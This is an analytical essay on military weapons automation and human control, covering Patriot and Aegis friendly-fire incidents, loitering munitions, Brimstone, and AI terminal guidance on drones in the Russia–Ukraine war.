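The operator actually has less time than this, because the ship must first establish a track and the interceptor needs time to reach its target. If these steps take 15 seconds in the first example, the operator can approve only five shots. Automatic mode removes the 10 seconds needed to approve each shot. The supervisor then needs to act only if the system picks a wrong target, but must notice the mistake within the same minute.

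Tank crews have even less time to react. An active protection system shoots down anti-tank missiles and rockets just before they hit the vehicle. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. All 17 of the systems they identified were designed to work without human approval, because nobody could give it in time.

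### Why automatic fire was acceptable

Armed forces wanted automatic fire because time was short, but they also had reasons to think it safe enough. Phalanx is meant to hit missiles, which have nobody on board. It protects a small area around a ship, often in open sea, and fires only at objects heading for the ship at a suitable speed. A commander decides when to switch it on, and an operator can stop it. The commander therefore has a good idea of what the gun will shoot at, which is close to what Article 36 later asked for.

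Patriot has fewer of these advantages. It defends a much larger area, which it often shares with friendly aircraft, so misidentifying a target can kill people. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use that mode.

The guidance lapsed once ballistic missiles became targets. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which come in too fast for an operator to manage each step. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. The Army kept using it and reduced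 the training and experience of its crews.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

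Several safeguards failed at once. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the crew had no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers had poor information about the airspace around them.

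The soldiers launched the missile themselves, in self-defence and within their rules. The inquiry concluded that they had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

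Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives a decision time of less than 10 seconds for the same incident. The difference matters because a better-trained crew could have used a minute to question the classification but could have done little in 10 seconds. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

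Commanders then added a human check. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

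Central Command's investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary gave no further detail. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley disagreed because he thought the crews in both incidents had acted as the Army trained them to. The officer's order in effect approved an attack, though he apparently did not realise it.

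The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. With that many flights, a system that mistakes just one in 20,000 for a missile will fire on about two friendly aircraft. American Patriot units did fire on two, which made up 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. At the same error rate, friendly aircraft would make up a much smaller share of engagements in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly flights.

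### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner without using automatic mode. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board, as a former American diplomat recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

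The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between detection and firing. An operator picked up an IFF signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from another aircraft near the airport, and announced that the contact was an F-14. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. He had known about the possible threat for less than four minutes and was occupied with the gunboats for much of that time.

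In the final minute, the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Aegis had correctly recorded it as climbing, and it was above 12,000 feet when he fired. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, favoured an explanation from the medical experts, which the U.S. Department of Defense published with the report. They described "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that does not fit. The Pentagon repeated the error in its first public account, saying that the airliner was diving, and also wrongly placed it outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the investigation corrected both claims.

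The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. But Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, a task the Navy left to human judgment, so this does not show that the system would not have fired on the airliner if it had been operating on its own. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, correctly judged the same contact to be no threat, partly because he had seen no radar emissions from a fighter.

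Human approval did not prevent the deaths on Flight 655 or in the Tornado. In both cases the people with the authority to fire believed a false classification, although the Vincennes crew caused most of the error themselves. But official inquiries investigate the shots that went wrong and do not count the cases where an operator saw a wrong classification and held fire, so these two incidents cannot show how often human approval works.

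### What changed after the accidents

After the F/A-18 shooting, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations in the war, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific permission for every shot. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

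The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and supporting them with new software, displays and training. The Army changed the software and planned a larger command centre to give crews a better picture of the airspace. But Hawley's 2007 report describes a test of the new software in which crews again shot at friendly aircraft "all-too-frequently". Ten years later, he said the Army had improved by adding oversight of firing decisions and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but that training was still too short.

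The Vincennes case also led to tighter procedures. Crist undertook to correct an instruction under which American ships labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted displays that showed clearly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But an earlier failure had the opposite effect. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles in 1987, revised rules stressed that commanders in the Gulf did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and the captain of the Vincennes was operating under those rules.

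Drone attacks have since put ships' crews under similar pressure. On 22 December 2024, after Yemen's Houthi movement launched drones and cruise missiles at an American carrier group, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed just behind another F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation, which blamed the captain's decision to shoot and failures in the IFF system and data links. The account does not indicate that the ship fired automatically.

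The Navy released its findings in December 2025. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials insisted the shooting was preventable despite the constant threat from missiles and drones. A person had already approved the shot, so another approval step was not the obvious remedy. The Navy instead spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

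Slow drones give an operator more time than missiles do, but they are cheap enough to launch in large numbers. The operator in the last row of the table could approve 10 shots, too few to stop 30 drones arriving together. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts a high level of automation against large missile salvoes, because operators who supervise too closely would be overwhelmed. His argument applies equally to drones if the defences can tell them from friendly aircraft. The reported measures in Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons did not address how to make that distinction.

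### What held automatic fire back

The campaign for meaningful human control cannot have delayed Phalanx, Aegis or Patriot, because it began decades after they entered service. Hawley says American air defences were subject to an older requirement, "positive human control", for roughly 20 years before 2017, but that nobody had clearly defined it. In his experience it had little effect on their development or use, because officials treated it as met if somebody was sitting at the controls. This is one person's account, though he was closely involved with Patriot throughout that period.

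The Army's original guidance against using Patriot's automatic mode is a better candidate for a rule that caused delay, since the mode was available in 1984 but crews first used it in combat in 1991. The guidance did restrict the mode's use against aircraft, but it did so because the system classified targets unreliably, and the shootings of 2003 suggest that this problem persisted. Patriot could not intercept ballistic missiles until it received upgrades that started in 1988, and lifting the guidance earlier would not have given it that ability any sooner. Crews turned to automatic mode against ballistic missiles in the first war in which they needed it.

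After 2 April 2003, the Air Force's rule was what kept Patriot from firing. The launchers, missiles and crews were in place and could have fired the same day if their authority to do so had been restored. The rule restricted the use of a weapon already in service, and the Air Force imposed it because the weapon and its crews had made fatal mistakes.

Active protection systems for tanks show how concern about accidents can also delay a weapon's entry into service. The United States pioneered the technology, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it had not formally fielded such a system by 2017. Israel had already used one, Trophy, in the 2014 Gaza war and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in its 2006 war in Lebanon. The American military's concerns included the systems' extremely short reaction time, their vulnerability to countermeasures and the danger their explosive rounds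 posed to civilians and friendly troops. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have resolved these concerns and would have made the systems useless.

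## Missiles and drones that search for their own targets

Phalanx and Patriot fire at objects that come towards them. Other weapons fly to an area and search for a target, so the people who launch them cannot know exactly what they will find. Engineers have built such weapons since the 1970s, with varying results. The US Navy retired its anti-ship Tomahawk missile, and the US Air Force never bought a small munition called LOCAAS. Israel exported its Harpy drone and then developed a version with an operator. Britain added laser guidance to its Brimstone missile so that a person could direct it onto a target.

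### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy began developing this missile in 1972 to counter Soviet warships armed with long-range missiles. A large warship could detect other ships only up to about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) away, so its crew would have to rely on reports from satellites and aircraft to locate more distant targets. The target would also keep moving while the missile flew. In *Outlaw Shark*, Holland describes how its developers gave the missile a search pattern modelled on the scout bombers at the Battle of Midway. In a test in December 1976, the missile, which had no link to a controller, flew 175 nautical miles towards its target and another 173 in the search pattern before finding it.

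The older the last report of a ship's position, the larger the area the missile had to search. At about 500 knots, the missile takes half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles, during which a ship at 30 knots can travel 15. Hess and Holland write in *Before and After Outlaw Shark* that reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive in exercises up to the early 1980s. In 20 minutes the ship could travel another 10 nautical miles, so it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 25 nautical miles and an area of about 1,960 square nautical miles. With an instant report, the radius would be 15 nautical miles and the area about 710 square nautical miles.

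Other ships in that circle could draw the missile away, and the Navy's sensors did not report all of them. To recognise the right ship, the missile listened for its radar signals, which worked only if the ship was transmitting. Soviet forces sent their missiles corrections from aircraft, but American submarine doctrine ruled this out because submarines had to stay hidden. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog post that draws on the naval historian Norman Friedman, gives the results of a simulation from the 1980s:

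| Outcome | Missiles | Share of 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended ship | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| Apparently hit nothing | 61 | 44% |

The Navy wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended ship. It counted even a hit on another enemy warship as a failure, so its dissatisfaction went beyond the danger to neutral ships.

In *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also warned that nobody had officially approved the need for the mission, that the threat was relatively low, and that ship identification was especially weak. Part of the trouble lay within the Navy. Hess and Holland recall that aviators feared satellites would weaken the case for patrol aircraft, while the offices responsible for ships and submarines did not want to pay for a targeting network.

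The missile nevertheless entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. The U.S. Naval Institute says its career was short because ships several hundred miles away were difficult to identify and target. Hess and Holland add that new satellites eventually cut the delay to seconds and also reported neutral ships. But by the time the Navy had installed all the equipment, the Soviet fleet was sending far fewer warships on distant deployments, and the Navy had converted most of the missiles to attack targets on land.

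Those conversions continued after the Kosovo war of 1999, in which American forces used more than 200 land-attack Tomahawks. Paul Lewis reported in *Flight International* that the Navy would convert 200 of its 500 deactivated anti-ship missiles for about $1.3 million each. The Navy began planning a new anti-ship version only in 2017, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Poor targeting had limited the original missile's usefulness for most of the 1980s, and the Navy then retired it because it no longer had a mission. None of these accounts mentions a demand that a person approve the missile's final choice of ship.

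### LOCAAS

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small powered munition that could fly 100 kilometres and then search up to 50 square kilometres. It scanned the ground with a laser seeker and compared what it detected with stored signatures of missile launchers, air defences and armoured vehicles. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Air Force wanted to use large numbers of these munitions against mobile launchers, which had been very hard to find in the 1991 Gulf War. The complete munition found and destroyed a target by itself for the first time in March 2003, according to the reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*.

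Barry Watts discussed the programme in a 2007 history of guided weapons for the CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington. He wrote that the recognition software had been the hardest part but had proved surprisingly successful. He concluded that the main barrier to such weapons was a "cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". His main evidence was that the Air Force had insisted on a data link to keep a human in the loop, although the purpose of the programme was to demonstrate a weapon that needed none.

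Other reports confirm that this demand affected the programme. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that LOCAAS had become the Air Force's top priority in weapons development, but that its future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop". The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, added a two-way satellite link. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the company then completed a flight test with an operator in the loop, during which the munition searched an area and reported the targets it found.

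The link did more than restrain the munitions. Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006) explain in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* that one operator could use it to monitor and redirect several munitions, which could also serve as scouts. A commander might have wanted this flexibility even without any worry about autonomous attacks.

The Air Force did not buy LOCAAS even with the link. If the lack of an operator had been its only objection, the link should have resolved that. Senior officers may still have distrusted the munition, but cost may also have been a reason. DARPA's original target was $33,000 per munition in 1998 dollars. By late 2005 the programme manager expected about $75,000, assuming an order of 50,000, which would have cost $3.75 billion. Watts still thought each munition a bargain compared with a cruise missile, but the Air Force would have had to pay for an entirely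 new stock of weapons.

The technology may also have been less ready than Watts believed. Lockheed reported five successful flights, only one of them with a live warhead, which is too few to show how often the software would pick a wrong target. At a hypothetical rate of one false identification per 1,000 square kilometres searched, a munition covering its full 50 square kilometres would make such a mistake about once in 20 flights, and 100 munitions would make about five mistakes. A weapon can therefore do well in a handful of tests and still be dangerous in large numbers.

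Boulanin and Verbruggen also name controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason for ending LOCAAS and similar American, British and German programmes, alongside technical problems and cost. However, they cite Watts for the Air Force's reluctance, so their account is not independent of his. Watts acknowledged that cost might have contributed to the US Army's decision to drop a related missile. No public Air Force document appears to explain why LOCAAS ended. The demand for an operator changed the design, but the evidence is too weak to say that it ended the programme.

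### Harpy and Harop

Israel took a different course with the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. The weapon grew out of the Israeli air force's experience in Lebanon in 1982, when it destroyed air defences with decoy drones and radar-homing missiles. The Harpy flies to an area that its users have set in advance, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar that it finds, without anyone approving the attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Israel sold the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries and dominated this market after the American, British and German programmes ended.

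A transmitting radar is comparatively easy to recognise because its signal identifies it. But if the enemy switches the radar off, a weapon that relies on the signal can't track it. Two upgraded versions of the Harpy, the Harop and the Harpy NG, can still hunt radars by themselves, but also have a mode with an operator. In this mode, cameras and heat sensors help to find targets such as armoured vehicles, and the operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this "human in the loop", although an operator who can only stop an attack would be "on the loop".

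In April 2016 Azerbaijan's armed forces used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. They hit six targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers, and reportedly had a human in the loop. Software that detects radar signals could not have found the bus, so the operator made more kinds of attack possible. This gives customers a good reason to want a human in the loop.

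This does not establish why Israel designed the Harop as it did, because the manufacturer may have been responding to customers who wanted more targets, more control, or both. There is also no sign that a human-control requirement delayed either weapon. Israel developed and exported the Harpy, an autonomous weapon for a narrow task, while other governments were abandoning theirs. But such weapons remained rare. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering munitions in service that could carry out an attack entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli.

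### Brimstone, a missile built to hunt tanks

Britain conceived the Brimstone missile during the Cold War to stop large formations of Soviet tanks. It cancelled the programme in 1990 and restarted it in 1992, after the Gulf War had shown the value of guided missiles fired from a distance. According to CSIS, Brimstone was due to enter service in 2001 but did not until 31 March 2005. The delays came from upgrades to its guidance and control software and to the Tornado, the aircraft that would carry it. The reported causes did not include a demand for human control.

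The Royal Air Force had asked for autonomy from the start because it wanted to reduce the work for the crew and destroy several targets in one pass. In a briefing for an American industry conference, Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, set out how an attack worked:

1. Before launch, the missile receives a target position, the points at which to start and stop searching, a point at which to destroy itself, and a mode of attack.
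2. At the start point, its radar begins to scan the ground, and its software detects and classifies objects.
3. If it finds a suitable target, it tracks and attacks it.
4. If it finds none, it destroys itself at the set point.

Missiles fired together could search separate areas or, against a column of vehicles, each attack a different one instead of all hitting the first tank. In 2005 trials, the air force fired 22 missiles at stationary and moving targets, and 21 hit. Mulholland called the missile "mature, capable and rigorously tested", but gave no figure for how often it would choose the wrong vehicle. He also listed software for urban areas and a data link among future improvements.

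### Why Britain added a laser

By then British forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and massed tanks were no longer the main target. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that the missile's radar could not reliably tell a school bus from a pickup truck carrying insurgents. The rules of engagement, which specify when and how forces may attack, required a person to watch the target until impact. The air force could not use the missile in these wars, even though it was in service.

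In 2007 the air force issued an urgent request for a second guidance mode. Engineers added a laser seeker to the missile's nose and kept the radar. In the new mode, someone keeps a laser beam pointed at the target and the missile follows the reflection. US Air Forces Central recorded the first operational flight with the dual-mode missile on 18 December 2008. The redesign therefore took between one and two years.

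The rules are not public, and British officials gave a broader reason for the change. FlightGlobal reported in June 2008 that the head of the air force, Sir Glenn Torpy, said it would provide "more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". FlightGlobal added that fire-and-forget attacks had troubled military planners and that a man in the loop would reduce mistakes and civilian harm. In 2011 it said more directly that the original seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement.

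The manufacturer's description supports both explanations. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018) advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". It also recommends the laser for stationary targets that radar detects poorly or not at all, and laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. The air force therefore had technical reasons to want the laser even under looser rules. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the dual-mode missile has no human-in-the-loop mode, but they also mention the optional laser guidance, so they were probably describing only the fire-and-forget mode.

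Britain kept the autonomous mode. Flight International reported after the upgrade that most of the missiles still had the original radar-only seeker. The dual-mode missiles could still attack by radar alone.

### Brimstone in Libya and Ukraine

Crews first used the autonomous mode in combat in Libya on 15 September 2011, six and a half years after the missile entered service. The Ministry of Defence announced the attack in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011). NATO had found a large concentration of armoured vehicles near Sebha, and Tornado crews fired about two dozen missiles at them under radar guidance. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. In earlier attacks in Libya and Afghanistan, crews had fired the missiles one at a time using laser guidance.

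At Sebha, many armoured vehicles were close together, like the targets the missile was originally designed to attack. NATO had already located this group, so the crews had arguably selected a discrete target group, and the attack might count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Ukraine began using the Brimstone missile in 2022. That May, The War Zone's *Truck-Mounted Brimstone Missile Launcher Emerges In Ukraine* described an improvised launcher, supposedly developed in Britain for Ukraine, and said the missile could find targets on its own within a designated area. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk of RUSI, a London defence institute, called Brimstone the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war up to then. Experts believed that Britain had supplied the original version. That version has no laser seeker,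 so if they were right, Ukrainian troops could fire it only in autonomous mode.

In November Britain confirmed that it was also sending the dual-mode Brimstone 2, The Armourer's Bench reports. Britain later promised another 200 missiles and began developing its own truck-launched version. According to Army Technology's *UK pledge to send 200 more Brimstone anti-tank missiles to Ukraine*, Ukraine's success with the missile is believed to have prompted that project. But there seems to be no public record of how many missiles Ukraine fired in each mode, how many hit, or whether any struck the wrong vehicle. Ukraine's use of the missile therefore shows that a force was willing to fire it, but not how well its software chose targets.

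### The obstacle in each case

Applying the binding-constraint test to weapons already in service requires identifying what prevented their use, or the use of their autonomous mode. The table lists the most likely obstacle for each weapon.

| Weapon and stage | Likely binding constraint | Would dropping human-control demands have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship Tomahawk, 1980s | Poor identification and slow targeting data, followed by the loss of its mission | No, since no such demand is known |
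| LOCAAS, up to 2007 | Unclear: distrust of autonomy, cost or doubts about reliability | Possibly |
| Harpy and Harop | None known | No known delay to remove |
| Brimstone, entry into service in 2005 | Guidance software and aircraft upgrades | No |
| Brimstone, use in Iraq and Afghanistan before the laser | Rules of engagement | Yes, but with more danger to civilians |

The Brimstone missile, which went unused for years in Iraq and Afghanistan, is the clearest case of a human-control requirement preventing a weapon's use. Without the requirement, the air force could have fired it at some vehicles as early as 2005. But the requirement mattered because the missile's radar could not distinguish those vehicles from civilian ones, so a better seeker might also have satisfied commanders.

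The anti-ship Tomahawk fits the formula less well. A weapon may go unused even after all four dates have passed if it has nothing to attack. This is roughly what happened to the Tomahawk, because most of the Soviet warships were gone by the time its targeting network was complete. The Navy had demonstrated an autonomous search for ships in 1976, but four decades passed before it planned another anti-ship Tomahawk.

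LOCAAS and Brimstone both gained a way for an operator to direct the attack, but only Brimstone was used in combat. Britain already owned the missiles and was fighting wars in which it wanted to use them, so it only had to modify them. The US Air Force would have had to buy tens of thousands of new munitions, and adding a data link did not reduce that cost.

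## Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have had urgent reasons to want weapons that work without an operator. Jamming defeats many of their drones by cutting or degrading the radio link to the operator, and each side hunts the other's drone pilots. There have been few formal limits on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of them. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, based the report on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. Ukraine says it always involves a person, while Russia appears to have no such limit, as iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* reported in August 2026. If human-control requirements were the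 main obstacle to autonomous weapons, they should have spread quickly in this war.

### How jamming cuts the link

The most common attack drones are small FPV (first-person-view) drones, of which Ukraine built more than 1.5 million in 2024. A pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into its target by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting powerful radio signals on the drone's frequencies.

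Russia jams drone signals in two main ways, according to CSIS. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so they jam a drone on its final approach. Larger systems with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming.

Even when the link between pilot and drone works, it can be slow, and CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds. In that time, a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 to 42 metres, so a pilot who aims at its position on the screen will aim behind it.

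### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon to its target over the last stretch of flight, usually after a person has chosen the target. In many drones in this war it takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones (2026). Ukrainian companies sell it as a module about the size of a bar of soap, with a small computer and sometimes a camera, which fits many kinds of drone. An attack goes roughly as follows:

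1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the video.
2. When a target such as a truck comes into view, the pilot flips a switch to lock on to it.
3. One algorithm tracks the truck from frame to frame, while another flies the drone towards it.
4. If the link still works, some modules let the pilot adjust the aim slightly. If the link fails, the drone continues alone.

Suppose the drone flies at 25 metres per second. It covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds and spends the final 10 seconds inside a jamming zone with a radius of 250 metres. The truck can travel almost 140 metres in those 10 seconds, so a drone that merely held its course would miss. With terminal guidance, the drone keeps following the truck after the jammer cuts its link.

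A drone used in this way is semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target. But once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian walks up to the truck. Russia has adopted the same arrangement. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they say strikes autonomously after operators have selected the target (Institute for the Study of War, 2025).

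### What the hit rates measure

According to the most widely quoted figures, this technology raises a drone's chance of success from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures come from Bondar's study, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated them on the day CSIS published it. Bondar writes that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but she did not take them from a trial or a count of attacks.

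In her study, operators at the front also said that without the software, most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Kirichenko (2025) uses the higher range as the baseline, writing that AI raised accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. The expected number of hits is the number of drones multiplied by the success rate.

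| Drones | Success rate | Expected hits per 100 drones | Drones needed per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software, general figure | 10–20% | 10–20 | 5–10 |
| Without the software, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 30–50 | 2–3.3 |
| With the software | 70–80% | 70–80 | 1.3–1.4 |

At the middle of each range, 100 drones achieve 15 hits without the software and 75 with it, a gain of 60. Skilled pilots gain only about 35 hits per 100 drones, so part of the benefit comes from making up for skill that most pilots lack. CSIS summarises the improvement as "three to four times", but its figures give a factor between 3.5 and 8.

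The software also pays for itself if these figures are roughly right. A cheap attack drone costs about $400, and a module costs $50 to $100. At $75 per module, equipping 100 drones raises their total cost from $40,000 to $47,500 but lowers the cost per hit from about $2,700 to about $630.

The reported hit rate of 70–80 per cent may overstate how effective the drones are. A hit does not always destroy the target, because the software guides the drone to a tank but not necessarily to its weakest point. It is unclear which drones the percentages cover. If jamming or bad weather stops half the drones launched before the pilot can see a target, terminal guidance cannot produce more than 50 hits per 100 launches, so the figure may describe only drones that got close enough to lock on, or attacks in good conditions. Some of the interviewees also worked for companies that sell the software.

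Even a smaller gain would help explain why armies have not rushed to remove the pilot. If 75 of 100 drones already hit targets that a person has chosen, removing the person can add at most 25 hits. Full autonomy is more useful where no link works or where there are too few pilots.

### What still limited the software

Bondar concluded in 2025 that autonomy in the full sense was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology, and AI in particular, was not good enough. Her sources included developers, who would normally have reason to exaggerate what their products can do. One company, The Fourth Law, described its plans to her in five stages:

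1. Terminal guidance for drones that crash into their targets, which was already in serial production and in use at the front.
2. Automatic release of bombs, so that the drone can return.
3. Software that finds and tracks targets by itself.
4. Navigation without satellite signals.
5. Automatic take-off and landing.

The company was testing the second and third stages at the time. It hoped that pilots would eventually only have to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. Another company, ZIR System, had software that could detect infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks, and lock on from a kilometre away.

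Recognising a truck or a soldier does not show which side they are on. A drone that strikes anything of the right type therefore has to be used in an area that contains only enemies, which commanders cannot guarantee near a moving front. With terminal guidance, the pilot judges whether the target is an enemy, using the video and whatever the unit knows about its own positions.

Decoys and camouflage create a similar problem. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions. Suppose an area contains 10 real tanks and 30 decoys, and the software attacks 90 per cent of the tanks and half the decoys. It will send drones at 9 tanks and 15 decoys, so most of the drones are wasted even though the software misses only one tank. CSIS also reports that AI can sometimes see through disguises that deceive people. But each side keeps changing its methods, so developers have to retrain their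 software on new footage. Fog, snow, darkness and dense towns also make recognition harder.

Training data was therefore a constraint, though Ukraine has eased it. The cabinet allowed manufacturers to train their models on combat footage through a secure platform, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. In spring 2026 the defence ministry also opened its data to companies from allied countries, and War on the Rocks (2026) reports that Britain became the first foreign partner to get access. The dataset holds more than five million annotated videos. Even so, Kramer's *Enter the killer robots* (New York Times, May 2026) described the use of AI in Ukrainian weapons as still in its infancy. Officials said the technology mostly identified military equipment rather than soldiers.

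Small drones also have limited computing power. Ukrainian developers train small models for particular tasks because these run on cheap chips. A more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, costs a few hundred dollars and could almost double the price of a $400 drone. This limit was already weakening in 2025, when The Fourth Law told Bondar that its recognition software ran efficiently on very cheap hardware.

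Money limits drone attacks of every kind. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told the Associated Press (2026) that his forces could strike seven times as many military targets in Crimea if Western allies delivered the funds they promised faster. He was not speaking about autonomous drones in particular.

### Ukraine's policy and its commanders

Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces wanted as much autonomy as possible but left decisions to attack to humans. By June 2026, the Ukrainian authorities had reportedly banned AI from the final stage of attacks. This claim comes from sources in Ukrainian defence companies, cited in Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account of a New Scientist article. The sources probably meant that software may not make the decision to attack, rather than that all AI is banned in the last seconds of flight, since drones use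 it for terminal guidance.

The legal status of the ban is uncertain because the defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions about it. A Slovenian account of the same reporting, *Potrjeno* (2026), does attribute the ban to ministry representatives as well as to the industry. It says their reason is that a human decision greatly reduces the risk of hitting Ukrainian troops or civilians. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi of the manufacturer Aero Center said the authorities were discussing with companies whether to relax the rules as AI improves.

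Some soldiers and suppliers share the government's caution. AI Directory reports that a Ukrainian commander told New Scientist his unit used only semi-autonomous tools, in which a person picks the target and starts the attack. He also referred to Ukraine's commitment to the law of war. Quantum Systems, a company that supplies reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, told Bondar that it wanted people to keep making the final decisions, for ethical and strategic reasons.

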